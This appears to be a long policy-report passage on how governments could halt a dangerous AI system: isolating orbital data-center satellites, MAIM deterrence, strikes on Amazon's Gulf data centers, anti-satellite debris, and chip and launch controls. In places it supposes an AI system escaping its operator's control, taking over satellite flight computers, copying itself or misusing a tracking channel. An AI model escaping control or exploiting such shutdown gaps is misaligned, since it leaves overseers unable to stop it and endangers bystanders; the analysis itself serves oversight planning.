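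The chips in an isolated satellite could keep running for a long time. Forethought assumes that about 9 percent of a satellite's computing capacity fails each year, so about 91 percent would still work after a year of isolation. Satellites that could no longer correct their orbits would fall within one to two years at the lower altitudes SpaceX plans to use. Those that could still correct their orbits might last for most of their five-year design life.

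Isolation could also endanger other satellites. At Starlink's rate of about 40 maneuvers per satellite a year, 1,000 satellites would make about 110 a day. Starlink satellites plan many of these maneuvers on board, but they need up-to-date tracking data from the ground. If officials blocked that data as well, the risk of collisions would rise every day. Leaving a narrow channel open for tracking data would be safer, though an operator or an AI system might be able to use it for something else.

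As on the ground, officials should normally try the stop command before they cut the links, unless the model is already attacking other computers or copying itself elsewhere. The order would matter less if the satellites carried a switch that stops the chips when the satellites lose contact.

### Real interruptions of satellite services

Several recent interruptions give some idea of how well isolation works. All of them affected communications satellites, because nobody has yet built a large orbital data center.

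| Case | Immediate cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Viasat in Europe, February 2022 | Attack through the ground network that disabled customers' modems | Weeks for some customers |
| Starlink worldwide, July 2025 | Software failure on the ground | About 2.5 hours |
| Starlink in Iran, 2026 | Jamming and false GPS signals | SpaceX restored service only partly |
| Starshield in Ukraine, October 2026 | Speed limit on moving terminals, origin disputed | About two days |
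| Starshield in Ukraine, November 2026 | The same, according to Ukraine | More than three weeks, according to Ukraine |

As Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled thousands of Viasat modems across Europe through a weakness in the ground network. The satellite still worked, but many customers could not get back online until they received new modems. The attack also harmed people far from the war, including operators in Germany who could no longer remotely monitor several thousand wind turbines.

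On July 24, 2025, Starlink's service went down in every region at once and stayed down for longer than the hour and a half or so that each satellite takes to circle the Earth. *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, explains why the satellites were unlikely to be the cause. If some of them had failed, service would have come and gone as they passed overhead. A SpaceX vice president blamed internal software that runs the core network and said that neither the satellites nor other hardware had failed, according to Engadget's *Starlink outage* (2025). SpaceX reportedly told resellers that the trouble began with an upgrade to its computing clusters on the ground.

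This Starlink outage shows that one company's central software can take an entire constellation out of service, which is partly encouraging for a halt. But if a data center constellation had received its commands through Starlink that evening, even a willing operator might have been unable to send a stop command for more than two hours.

Jamming has had mixed results. Russia began jamming Starlink in Ukraine in 2022, and SpaceX largely overcame it with software updates. Iran's more sophisticated campaign in 2026 caused the loss of more than 80 percent of data packets, according to Forethought. SpaceX then reduced the loss to around 10 percent in some areas but did not fully restore service.

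Losing 80 percent of packets makes video calls impossible, but it might not stop an AI model from communicating. If each packet has a one-in-five chance of arriving, the sender needs an average of five attempts per packet. A page of text takes only a few kilobytes, so software designed for bad connections could still get a model's answers or instructions through. Such jamming would hurt a commercial service much more than an agent that only occasionally needed to send a short message.

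### The speed limit in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink, to control drones and communicate from moving vehicles. In mid-October 2026, without warning, their terminals began losing connection when they moved too fast, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. Some drones lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds while flying at only 110 to 120 kilometers an hour, and at least one unit canceled missions. Within days, a source in Ukraine's defense ministry said that Starshield terminals were working again while moving.

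On November 12, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the speed limit on terminals had been back for several days along the entire front line and over occupied territory. The limit was 161 kilometers an hour, too slow for aircraft trying to intercept Russia's jet-powered drones. SpaceX denied that the limit had returned and said there had been "no change" (Altman, 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*). A Ukrainian official said that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). Zelensky was still complaining about the limit in early December.

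Nobody has established who restricted Ukraine's use of Starshield. In October Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and that the military, and ultimately the president, decided on any limits. Administration officials denied ordering the restrictions. Altman cites a Wall Street Journal report that Musk gave the October order. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by December 2, Ukraine had said SpaceX cited a technical issue, Musk had said he restricted only Starlink, and NATO could not tell who had imposed the limit.

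If Ukraine's account is right, someone with access to the network can restrict one group of users in one region when they move faster than a certain speed, while everyone else stays online. The terminals' software appears to allow this. *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (2026) documents that the software's list of reasons for an outage includes "moving while not allowed". A similar control could cut off one AI model's traffic with little harm to other customers.

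The dispute also suggests that verification would be difficult. Soldiers could measure the effect of the speed limit every day, yet several governments and the company could not agree on whether it existed or who had set it. Officials trying to confirm that 1,000 satellites had unloaded a model would have much less evidence, unless they could inspect the operator's records themselves.

### Why servicing craft cannot yet stop a constellation

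A government could also send a spacecraft to grab a satellite and move it without breaking it apart. The craft might turn the satellite's panels away from the sun or tow it down into the atmosphere. NSDPI reports that China's Shijian-21 docked with another satellite and moved it to a different orbit. NSDPI says the United States lacks this ability, but an American company, Northrop Grumman, docked its MEV-1 craft with a commercial satellite in 2020 and returned it to service. Both missions took place around 36,000 kilometers up and dealt with one satellite at a time.

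With 1,000 targets, the main problem is time. A single craft that needed a week to approach, capture and move each satellite would take 19 years to finish. A hundred craft could finish in ten weeks, but nobody has a fleet of that size. The operator could also launch replacements. SpaceX's filing gives a weight of three tons per satellite, so a Starship carrying 150 tons could launch about 50 at once, about as many as one servicing craft could remove in a year. For this reason, Forethought concludes that the defender, in this case the operator, probably has the advantage. A government could weaken that advantage by grounding the operator's rockets, if they launch from its territory.

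Fuel is a problem in some orbits but not in others. SpaceX's proposed layout puts about 5,000 satellites in each dawn-dusk plane, and a craft could move along such a plane fairly cheaply. The satellites in its other orbits are spread over many planes, tilted differently in space. To move from one plane to another, a craft has to change its velocity by:

change in velocity = 2 × orbital speed × sin(half the angle between the planes)

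A craft orbiting at 7.6 kilometers a second must change its velocity by about 800 meters a second to cross the six degrees between neighboring orbital planes. That is 16 times the 50 meters a second that SpaceX plans to reserve for disposing of a satellite. A craft could save fuel by waiting for its orbit to drift into line with the next plane, but this could take weeks or months.

Capturing a satellite against its operator's will would be difficult too. The operator could move it away as the servicing craft approached, and designers may leave out docking ports to make tampering harder. A clumsy approach could also break off part of a large solar panel and create debris. For now, servicing craft might help stop a few satellites that kept running after a stop command had shut down the rest.

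### Leicht's argument

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks that moving data centers into orbit would remove much of a government's practical control over them. Leicht makes the case in *Escape Velocity* (2026), which rests on four claims:

1. Governments can control AI partly because its computers are in buildings that officials can enter or have disconnected.
2. The law still applies to a company that moves its chips into orbit. American courts, Congress and the president keep their authority over American companies and their satellites.
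3. Nobody can send troops into a satellite, and no power company can turn off its electricity.
4. If a company defies the government, or an AI system stops responding to the company, officials can only seek an injunction or try to shoot the satellites down.

Leicht concludes that governments should insist on a remote shutdown system before companies launch enough computing power to be dangerous. Without one, governments might do too little about a serious threat or destroy valuable satellites in response to a minor one.

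The claims about the law and physical access are correct, but the contrast with data centers on the ground is weaker than it looks. Officials facing an unwilling American operator would probably have to go to court over a building too, as Colgan and colleagues found, so an injunction would be the likely first step in either case. Enforcement would differ, because officials could eventually enter a data center on the ground and switch off the machines by hand, while for satellites they would have to enter the control center and get the keys.

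Leicht's last claim leaves out that possibility. A company that defies an injunction still has engineers, offices and a control center on the ground, and some of the engineers might cooperate when the police arrive. Officials would then have a third option between a court order and a missile. This option would fail if the company destroyed the keys or ran its satellites from another country, or if an AI system had taken over the flight computers.

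Leicht considers the ground stations but doubts that they would give governments lasting power in an extreme case. Losing them would hurt the owner and reduce traffic for a while, but the AI agents in orbit could carry on, and anyone with a backup site could restore the connection. This argument is persuasive for a system that is improving itself and doesn't need customers, but less so for a company selling a service, which would lose its revenue as soon as users lost access. Cutting the connection to the ground would also be enough for many of the minor incidents that worry Leicht, such as an agent that breaks into other companies' computers but has not spread to them.

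### Why orbit could make a halt easier

In some ways, a constellation would be easier to stop than the same number of chips on the ground. One company would operate all 1,000 satellites, whereas to stop every copy of Fable 5, officials would have had to check with Anthropic and three cloud companies. The satellites would probably be nearly identical, so one tested command could work on all of them. Officials would also know how many satellites there were, because the operator cannot hide one or launch another in secret.

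Nobody works on board an orbital data center, so nobody can bypass a power switch or restart a server by hand. After the flight computers have cut the power, the operator can restore it only by sending another command, and officials in the control center can prevent that. To prevent a restart at a data center on the ground, officials would have to guard the building.

Fewer copies of the model might exist elsewhere, too. Forethought suggests launching the satellites without a model, then either training one in orbit or sending up its weights over an encrypted link, and never sending the weights back down. If a company trained the model in orbit and kept no copy on the ground, stopping the constellation would stop the model everywhere. But if it sent the weights up from Earth, at least one copy would have existed on the ground, and officials would have to find out what happened to it.

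Most of these advantages depend on someone being able to send commands that the satellites will accept. If the operator cooperates, 1,000 satellites might be easier to shut down than 20 data centers with different owners. If the operator has lost control, officials will have a complete list of the satellites but no way to switch them off. Leicht's argument is therefore strongest when a system has escaped its operator's control, and weakest when the operator is an ordinary company with assets on the ground that it could lose.

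It also matters who controls the ground equipment. If a Chinese constellation were running a dangerous model, American officials could not give its operator orders or enter the control center. According to NSDPI, China has made agreements to set up 18 stations in other countries for tracking and commanding satellites. The Americans could ask the host governments to close those stations, but the ones in China would stay open unless Beijing agreed to help.

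## Destroying data centers, and threatening to

When a foreign government runs a dangerous AI system, or protects the company that runs it, other governments cannot order a halt or send police into the control center. They could still attack the computers, or threaten to, hoping the owner shuts the system down first. Iran's attacks in 2026 disabled Amazon data centers for more than six months, but most customers moved their work to other countries. Nobody has attacked an orbital data center. Shooting down enough satellites to stop a large one would be expensive and could leave debris in orbit for decades.

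### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for stopping AI projects by threatening to attack them is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. The argument has three premises: rivals can see a dangerous project, they can disable it, and a government that knows this will hold back.

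The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because each could retaliate, but MAIM relies on striking first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare it to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear program, which included bombing Fordow. A government would begin with milder sabotage, such as hacking, and fire missiles only as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat would delay superintelligence for some years, until countries can verify limits on one another's AI. The threat applies mainly to systems still in training, which are easier to stop than finished models.

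### Whether rivals can see the project

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold disputes the first premise, arguing that a rival's progress is hard to observe and that a sudden jump in capability could catch other countries off guard. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND worry that a government with poor intelligence could make the opposite mistake and attack too early.

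Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also want countries to reduce the dangers through inspections and chips that report their location. The reply is only partly convincing, because a misreading does more damage when governments have prepared to act on it.

They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. It is also hard to detect, because satellite images cannot show it and a rival would need spies, hackers or inspectors. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it would take months to years.

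### Whether they can disable it

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects easy to sabotage. Their data centers cost billions of dollars and are hard to build underground because they produce so much heat, most developers have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies. Protecting all of this would take years and slow the developer down.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, points out that a determined country might still train AI in hardened underground sites or spread the training over many locations. Better security could also make the threat more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, and a country would have no milder way to show that it was serious.

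MAIM therefore requires developers to keep their models away from terrorists and criminals while leaving rival governments able to watch and sabotage them, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains. This corresponds to roughly level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. At that level, state agencies could also steal the weights, which would make a later halt much harder.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

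Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has happened. Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no such line. A country could enlarge its data centers and training runs gradually, without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the line, and add that vague threats can also work. For example, the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, and nobody has taken the grid down.

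A more basic objection concerns what the threatened country has to lose. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* defines deterrence as imposing a cost that makes an action less attractive. Rehman and colleagues note that a country that gives up its project loses the project, which is also what it would lose in an attack. It might as well continue and hope. Suppose success is worth V to the country, an attack would stop the project with probability p, and a failed attempt costs C more than never having tried. Going ahead is worthwhile if:

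(1 − p) × V > p × C

If C is close to zero, the threat fails unless the attack is certain to work. In practice C would be substantial, because the computers in a one-gigawatt data center cost $25.6 billion by Forethought's figures, and because an attack could start a war. But a government that expected superintelligence to make it the dominant power might put V even higher.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a country that refused to stop. Small attacks would show the country how far its rivals were prepared to go, and would force it to spend money on protection instead of research. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM would delay a project, but it is weaker than the original claim that the threat would prevent one.

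Delaney puts numbers on a slightly different version of the argument, in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

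Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgments, but they help explain how people who accept most of the reasoning can still doubt the conclusion.

Some researchers at RAND would rely less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand disruption, so that rivals gain less from attacking it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience might make war less likely, but it could also make the industry harder for its own government to shut down.

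### How the type of site changes the argument

Underground, dispersed and orbital data centers weaken MAIM in different ways.

| Type of site | Can rivals see it? | Can they disable it? |
|---|---|---|
| One large building | Yes, but not what its chips are doing | Yes |
| Underground | Less easily, though a large site needs outlets for its heat | With difficulty, and they may be unable to check the result |
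| Dispersed | They may find the sites without learning that they work together | Only by stopping every site that could carry on alone |
| In orbit | Yes, but not what its chips are doing | One satellite at a time, with thousands left |

On this basis, Delaney advises governments that favor MAIM to build data centers in remote places, away from cities and military bases, so that rivals could sabotage them with less loss of life. Governments that prefer to race should instead harden their data centers and invest in distributed training. A rival that sees a country tunneling might therefore conclude that it intends to race, even if the data center's owner only wants protection from storms or terrorists.

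When data centers are dispersed across borders, an attacker may also have to decide whether to strike sites in countries that have no part in the dispute. Iran faced a similar choice in 2026 and attacked American-owned data centers in two neighboring states.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it, though AWS described only the two Emirati sites as "directly struck," according to *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (Bloomberg, 2026). The company reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from putting out fires. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and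 said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

AWS divides each region into zones, separate groups of data centers that can take over from one another. Losing one data center usually matters little, as Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told Fortune (2026), but losing several can leave too little capacity for the work. The attacks took out two of the three zones in the Emirates and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Many customers had prepared only for the failure of one zone. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments.

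AWS advised customers to move their services to other parts of the world, and many did so within days. The business news service EnterpriseAM reported that the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery service Talabat and the trading app Sarwa were soon working again, as affected services moved to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. The app and call center of the bank ADCB were still down at that point. EnterpriseAM had to move its own website and restore missing data by hand from its office systems. Moving was harder for customers whose data had to stay in the country by law.

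The later attacks are less well documented:

- In late March, AWS's Bahrain region suffered a second disruption linked to the war, according to Gulf News' *Cloud disruption in Bahrain pushes firms to shift workloads amid conflict risks*.
- On April 1, local media reported that missiles had hit a site of the Bahraini telecom company Batelco that houses AWS equipment, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services In First Strike*. The Revolutionary Guards said the next day that they had destroyed Amazon's cloud center in Bahrain, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026).
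- On July 21, the Guards again said that they had "destroyed" Amazon's main site there, this time with cruise missiles. Amazon and the American and Bahraini governments had not responded when Kamiar (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, reported the claim.

The Guards' second claim of destruction casts doubt on their first, unless they meant different buildings. But the damage was severe. At the end of April, AWS said neither region could support customers' applications, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). On September 15 it announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. The damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and was more than the backup arrangements could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only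 in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions by then. It was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for reopening.

The attacks only indirectly test whether destroying data centers can halt an AI model, because Iran was not trying to stop a particular one. The attacks stopped the machines quickly and for a long time, but a model that AWS served from several regions would have lost some capacity and kept running, as Careem and Talabat did. Only a model whose sole copy was in the Bahrain region would have been lost permanently. The attacks also did a lot of harm to bystanders, who could not reach their banks.

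The attacks may also make future data centers harder to destroy. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the Emirates are now considering underground ones.

### Debris from anti-satellite tests

China, India and Russia have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile since 2007. The fragment counts below cover only pieces large enough to track from the ground, roughly 10 centimeters across or more. Smaller pieces are far more numerous and can still wreck a satellite.

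| Test | Altitude | Tracked fragments | How long they stayed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | about 860 km | about 3,500 | Most were still in orbit 15 years later |
| India, March 2019 | about 280 km | about 130 | The last fell after about three years |
| Russia, November 2021 | about 480 km | more than 1,500 | Most fell within about two years |

Altitude explains most of the difference in how long the debris lasted. In low orbits, thin air slows fragments until they fall, but at 860 kilometers the air is so thin that this can take decades or longer. Even a low test can throw some pieces much higher, which is why India's debris took years to clear instead of weeks. After the Russian test, the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their spacecraft.

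In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. That December, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on other countries to make the same promise. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained. The promise covers only tests, so it would not prevent the United States from using such a missile in a war or an emergency.

Debris near the bottom of SpaceX's licensed range, at 500 kilometers, would stay in orbit for years, and debris near the top, at about 1,000, would stay for longer than a human lifetime. There would also be far more of it than in any test. If each of the 1,000 satellites in the earlier example broke into 1,500 to 3,500 trackable pieces, the total would be 1.5 to 3.5 million. Ground stations now track only tens of thousands of objects in orbit. The estimate is crude, because the number of fragments depends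 on the satellite's weight and how the missile hits it, but even a tenth as many would outnumber the objects tracked now. Fragments could then hit other satellites and create more fragments, a chain reaction known as Kessler syndrome.

### The cost of shooting down a constellation

A missile that can reach a satellite costs tens of millions of dollars, but a mass-produced data center satellite might cost only about $3 million to $5 million. That figure is based on Forethought's estimates for orbital computing and covers a 100-kilowatt satellite, its chips, and a launch at the much lower prices that SpaceX hopes to reach.

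At $20 million per missile and one missile per satellite, destroying 1,000 satellites would cost $20 billion. Replacing them would cost the operator $3 billion to $5 billion, so the attacker would spend four to seven times as much. SpaceX's planned 175-kilowatt satellites would cost more, roughly $5 million to $8 million each, so the attacker would spend between two and four times as much as the operator. Missiles that missed would increase the attacker's costs.

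The ratio matters most in a long contest, where the operator keeps launching satellites and the attacker keeps firing missiles. In a single emergency, a large country could afford $20 billion to stop a system it believed threatened its survival. It would be more likely to run out of missiles than money. Each of the three tests destroyed one satellite, on a date the military chose, and no country has shown that it can destroy hundreds in a few days. If a Starship carries 50 satellites, the operator could replace all 1,000 with 20 launches.

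An attacker could use fewer missiles by relying on debris from the satellites it hit to destroy others, but it could not control which satellites the debris hit or how long the destruction took. The shutdown would be slow and incomplete, and it would harm almost everyone who uses low orbit, probably including the attacker.

### Leicht's case for anti-satellite weapons

Leicht calls for a remote shutdown system and also offers what the essay describes as a careful defense of weaponizing space. The case depends on powerful AI moving into orbit. If it does, and nobody can destroy the satellites, nothing would deter their owner from doing something reckless, such as letting AI systems improve themselves without limits. Other countries might see that as similar to a missile launch with an unknown target.

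Leicht thinks the attacker starts with an advantage, because an operator cannot hide a satellite or put it in a bunker. The attacker could lose this advantage if one country learned to launch satellites faster than its rivals could build weapons. Debris would then protect the leader, because a rival that shot down the leader's satellites would find it harder to launch satellites of its own. To prevent this, Leicht suggests that countries build large numbers of ground-based anti-satellite weapons. The threat to make orbit unusable would put the most pressure on the country with the most satellites.

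Leicht concedes that such weapons are imprecise, likely to escalate a conflict and "sometimes suicidal". They would make satellites harder to insure and might end the orbital computing business. Leicht thinks countries that cannot launch their own data centers might not mind, because the industry threatens to leave them without influence over AI.

The cost comparison weakens the claim that the attacker has the advantage. A single satellite is easy to attack, but a constellation of thousands can lose many and keep running the model. These weapons mainly threaten low orbit as a whole, so they would work better as a deterrent than as a way to stop the model. They also share a problem with MAIM, because a government cannot see from the ground whether a constellation has begun the activity it wants to deter. The threat would not deter an AI system that had escaped its owner's control unless the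 system had a reason to avoid losing the satellites.

Countries outside the dispute would bear much of the harm. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that debris could damage satellites used for weather forecasting, navigation and disaster response for years after the attack. The owner's government might also take an attack on a data center as the start of a campaign against all its satellites, including those it relies on to detect missiles. It might respond before it learned that the attacker wanted to stop only one AI system. Jamming would carry less of this risk and leave no debris, though it would not switch off the chips.

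### What the law allows

In peacetime, the UN Charter forbids countries from using force against each other, except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Self-defense normally requires an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how imminent an attack must be before a country may strike first. Training a powerful model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defense. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and existing law is closer to their view.

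During a war, armed forces may attack military objectives, which are things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. They must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the advantage they expect. A commercial data center can become a military objective if an army uses it. Even if Iran was right that Amazon's sites supported the US military, it had to weigh the harm to the civilians who depended on them. An attack on a satellite would have to pass the same test, and the expected harm would include debris damage to countries that were not fighting.

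The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not missiles aimed at satellites. A government would not be using force against another country if it shot down satellites on its own registry, as the United States might if an American company lost control of a US-registered constellation. The government would still have to consider other countries' interests in space, and under a 1972 convention it could owe compensation if the debris damaged their satellites.

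The Lowy Institute wants governments to settle the wartime status of orbital data centers before companies launch them. It argues that a purely civilian data center should not have the same status as one that helps an army choose targets. That distinction will be hard to apply if the operator's software moves military and civilian work among identical satellites, because an enemy could not tell which satellites were doing military work. Operators could make the distinction easier to apply by keeping military work on separate satellites and saying so publicly.

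The institute also recommends crisis lines between governments, cloud companies and satellite operators, so that nobody mistakes a malfunction for an attack. Officials should use the same lines when they order a shutdown. Otherwise, a foreign government that saw 1,000 satellites go quiet at once might assume the satellites had been attacked.

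## Limiting chips and launches

A government that cannot stop machines already running may still be able to keep their operator from adding more. An AI deployment needs new chips to grow, and an orbital one also needs rockets to replace satellites that fail. A few companies control the supply of both. Cutting off either works slowly, because chips last for years.

### Who makes AI chips

One to three companies dominate each main stage of making an AI chip. The table shows their positions in late 2025, mostly as described in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

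| Stage | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| The most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | The large majority |

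TSMC made most AI chips using versions of a single manufacturing process, which probably only two or three factories supported. Nvidia's position is the weakest of the four, because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips.

How soon a cutoff would matter depends on the stage. An operator that could no longer buy finished chips would stop growing once it had installed the ones in stock. If ASML stopped selling lithography machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it has, so the effect might take years to reach a data center. The effect would also last longer, because a factory that never got its machines would have produced chips for many years.

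Only the governments of these companies' home countries can easily use this power. France or Brazil could ask the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan to restrict an operator's supply, but has little supply of its own to withhold.

### American export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. According to the Commerce Department's export office, BIS (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions.

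Suppliers of advanced chips now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or any other place under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s at 15,840 units each. Data centers count together if a network lets them share resources and balance their work as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by splitting its chips among them.

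The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt. At the same time, BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had stopped enforcing within months. That rule would have required licenses for chips worldwide and for exports of some model weights.

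These controls are much too slow to serve as a halt. Data centers that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or stop.

Export controls also do little to keep chips out of orbit. Under American law, launching a payload is not in itself an export, so a company launching from the United States needs no export license to put its chips into space. Sending the chips to a foreign launch site would be an export. A government that wants to limit computing in orbit therefore has to control launches.

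### Rockets, licenses and launch sites

Only SpaceX's Starship is on course to launch large orbital data centers cheaply within the next few years. Forethought estimates that Starship's competitors are three to five years behind. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tons to low orbit, compared with 150 to 200 for Starship, and Blue Origin has shelved work on a reusable upper stage. China's Long March 9, designed to carry 150 tons, is unlikely to fly before 2030. Europe, Japan and India have no comparable rocket under development.

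SpaceX needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for every Starship launch. As of May 2026, the FAA's approvals for launch sites allowed a total of 145 Starship launches a year. At 50 satellites per launch, SpaceX could launch 7,250 a year and would need almost 14 years to launch the first 100,000, even if it replaced none. Its FCC authorization requires that many by November 2035. The FAA could therefore limit the fleet by declining to raise the cap.

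Federal law also lets the transportation secretary, who oversees the FAA, immediately stop a licensed launch if it endangers public safety, national security or foreign policy interests. The order stays in force while the company appeals. American officials now have no power this strong over the satellites' computers, but stopping launches does not affect satellites already in orbit. Leicht likewise expects governments to control future launches much better than existing deployments.

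Launching from another country would not easily free SpaceX from these controls, because an American company needs an FAA license there too. Suitable sites are also scarce, because rockets bound for the sunniest orbits fly roughly north or south and need open ocean below in case they fail. Leicht names Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia as democracies with suitable coasts. China has some power over supply because it dominates the manufacture of solar panels, which every orbital data center needs in large numbers.

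Limiting launches would be much less effective against a small fleet. A hundred of SpaceX's planned satellites would weigh roughly 250 to 360 tons, so New Glenn could lift them in six to eight launches if they fit inside the rocket. At the May 2026 price of about $1,500 per kilogram, the launches would cost $375 million to $540 million, which is too expensive for commercial use but which a large government could afford.

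### How fast an orbital fleet shrinks

Once launches stop, an orbital fleet can only shrink. At Forethought's assumed loss of 9 percent a year, the share of its computing capacity left after *t* years is:

share left = 0.91ᵗ

After five years, 62 percent of the fleet's original capacity would still work. Capacity would fall to half after a little over seven years.

It would shrink faster if the satellites retired at the end of their five-year design life. How much faster depends on their ages when launches stop. The last column of the table assumes that the operator had launched satellites at a steady rate for the previous five years.

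| Years after the last launch | Capacity left if satellites keep running | Capacity left if satellites retire at age five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 76% |
| 2 | 83% | 54% |
| 3 | 75% | 34% |
| 4 | 69% | 16% |
| 5 | 62% | 0% |
| 10 | 39% | 0% |

An operator that could not launch replacements would probably keep its old satellites running as long as possible. In Forethought's design, the solar panels could still power all the surviving chips after ten years, because they start with about 50 percent more capacity than needed and lose 8 percent of their output a year. The thrusters are more likely than the panels to end a satellite's life, because they are rated for only about five years. Below 600 kilometers, thin air pulls down a satellite without working thrusters within a few years. Higher satellites could stay up much longer, but at 800 to 1,000 kilometers radiation might start to degrade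 their chips within a year or two unless they carried heavier shielding. The true decline would probably lie between the two columns.

The 9 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from failures in a Meta data center on the ground, and nobody has run thousands of AI chips in orbit over several years. If 20 percent failed each year, the fleet would fall to half its capacity in about three years.

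At any of these rates, a fleet would lose chips too slowly to help in an emergency. A fleet of 100 satellites with 72 chips each would still have about 6,550 of its 7,200 chips a year after its last launch. But if countries had agreed to keep large AI systems out of orbit, a ban on launches could make the agreement last. Other countries could see a large rocket launch, so an operator that broke the agreement could not rebuild its fleet in secret.

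### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement*, which MIRI published in November 2025, is the most detailed proposal for controlling AI through its chips. It would ban the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition and approve major decisions, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assigned inspections to a central international agency. The later draft relies more on the two countries' intelligence services, since each country would trust its own more than an outside body.

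The main provisions on chips are:

- Within 120 days, countries would register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Inspectors would need physical access to each site, for example within 12 hours of an airport with international flights. Countries could not use so many sites that monitoring became impractical.
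- Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.
- Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. They could not sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement without special permission.

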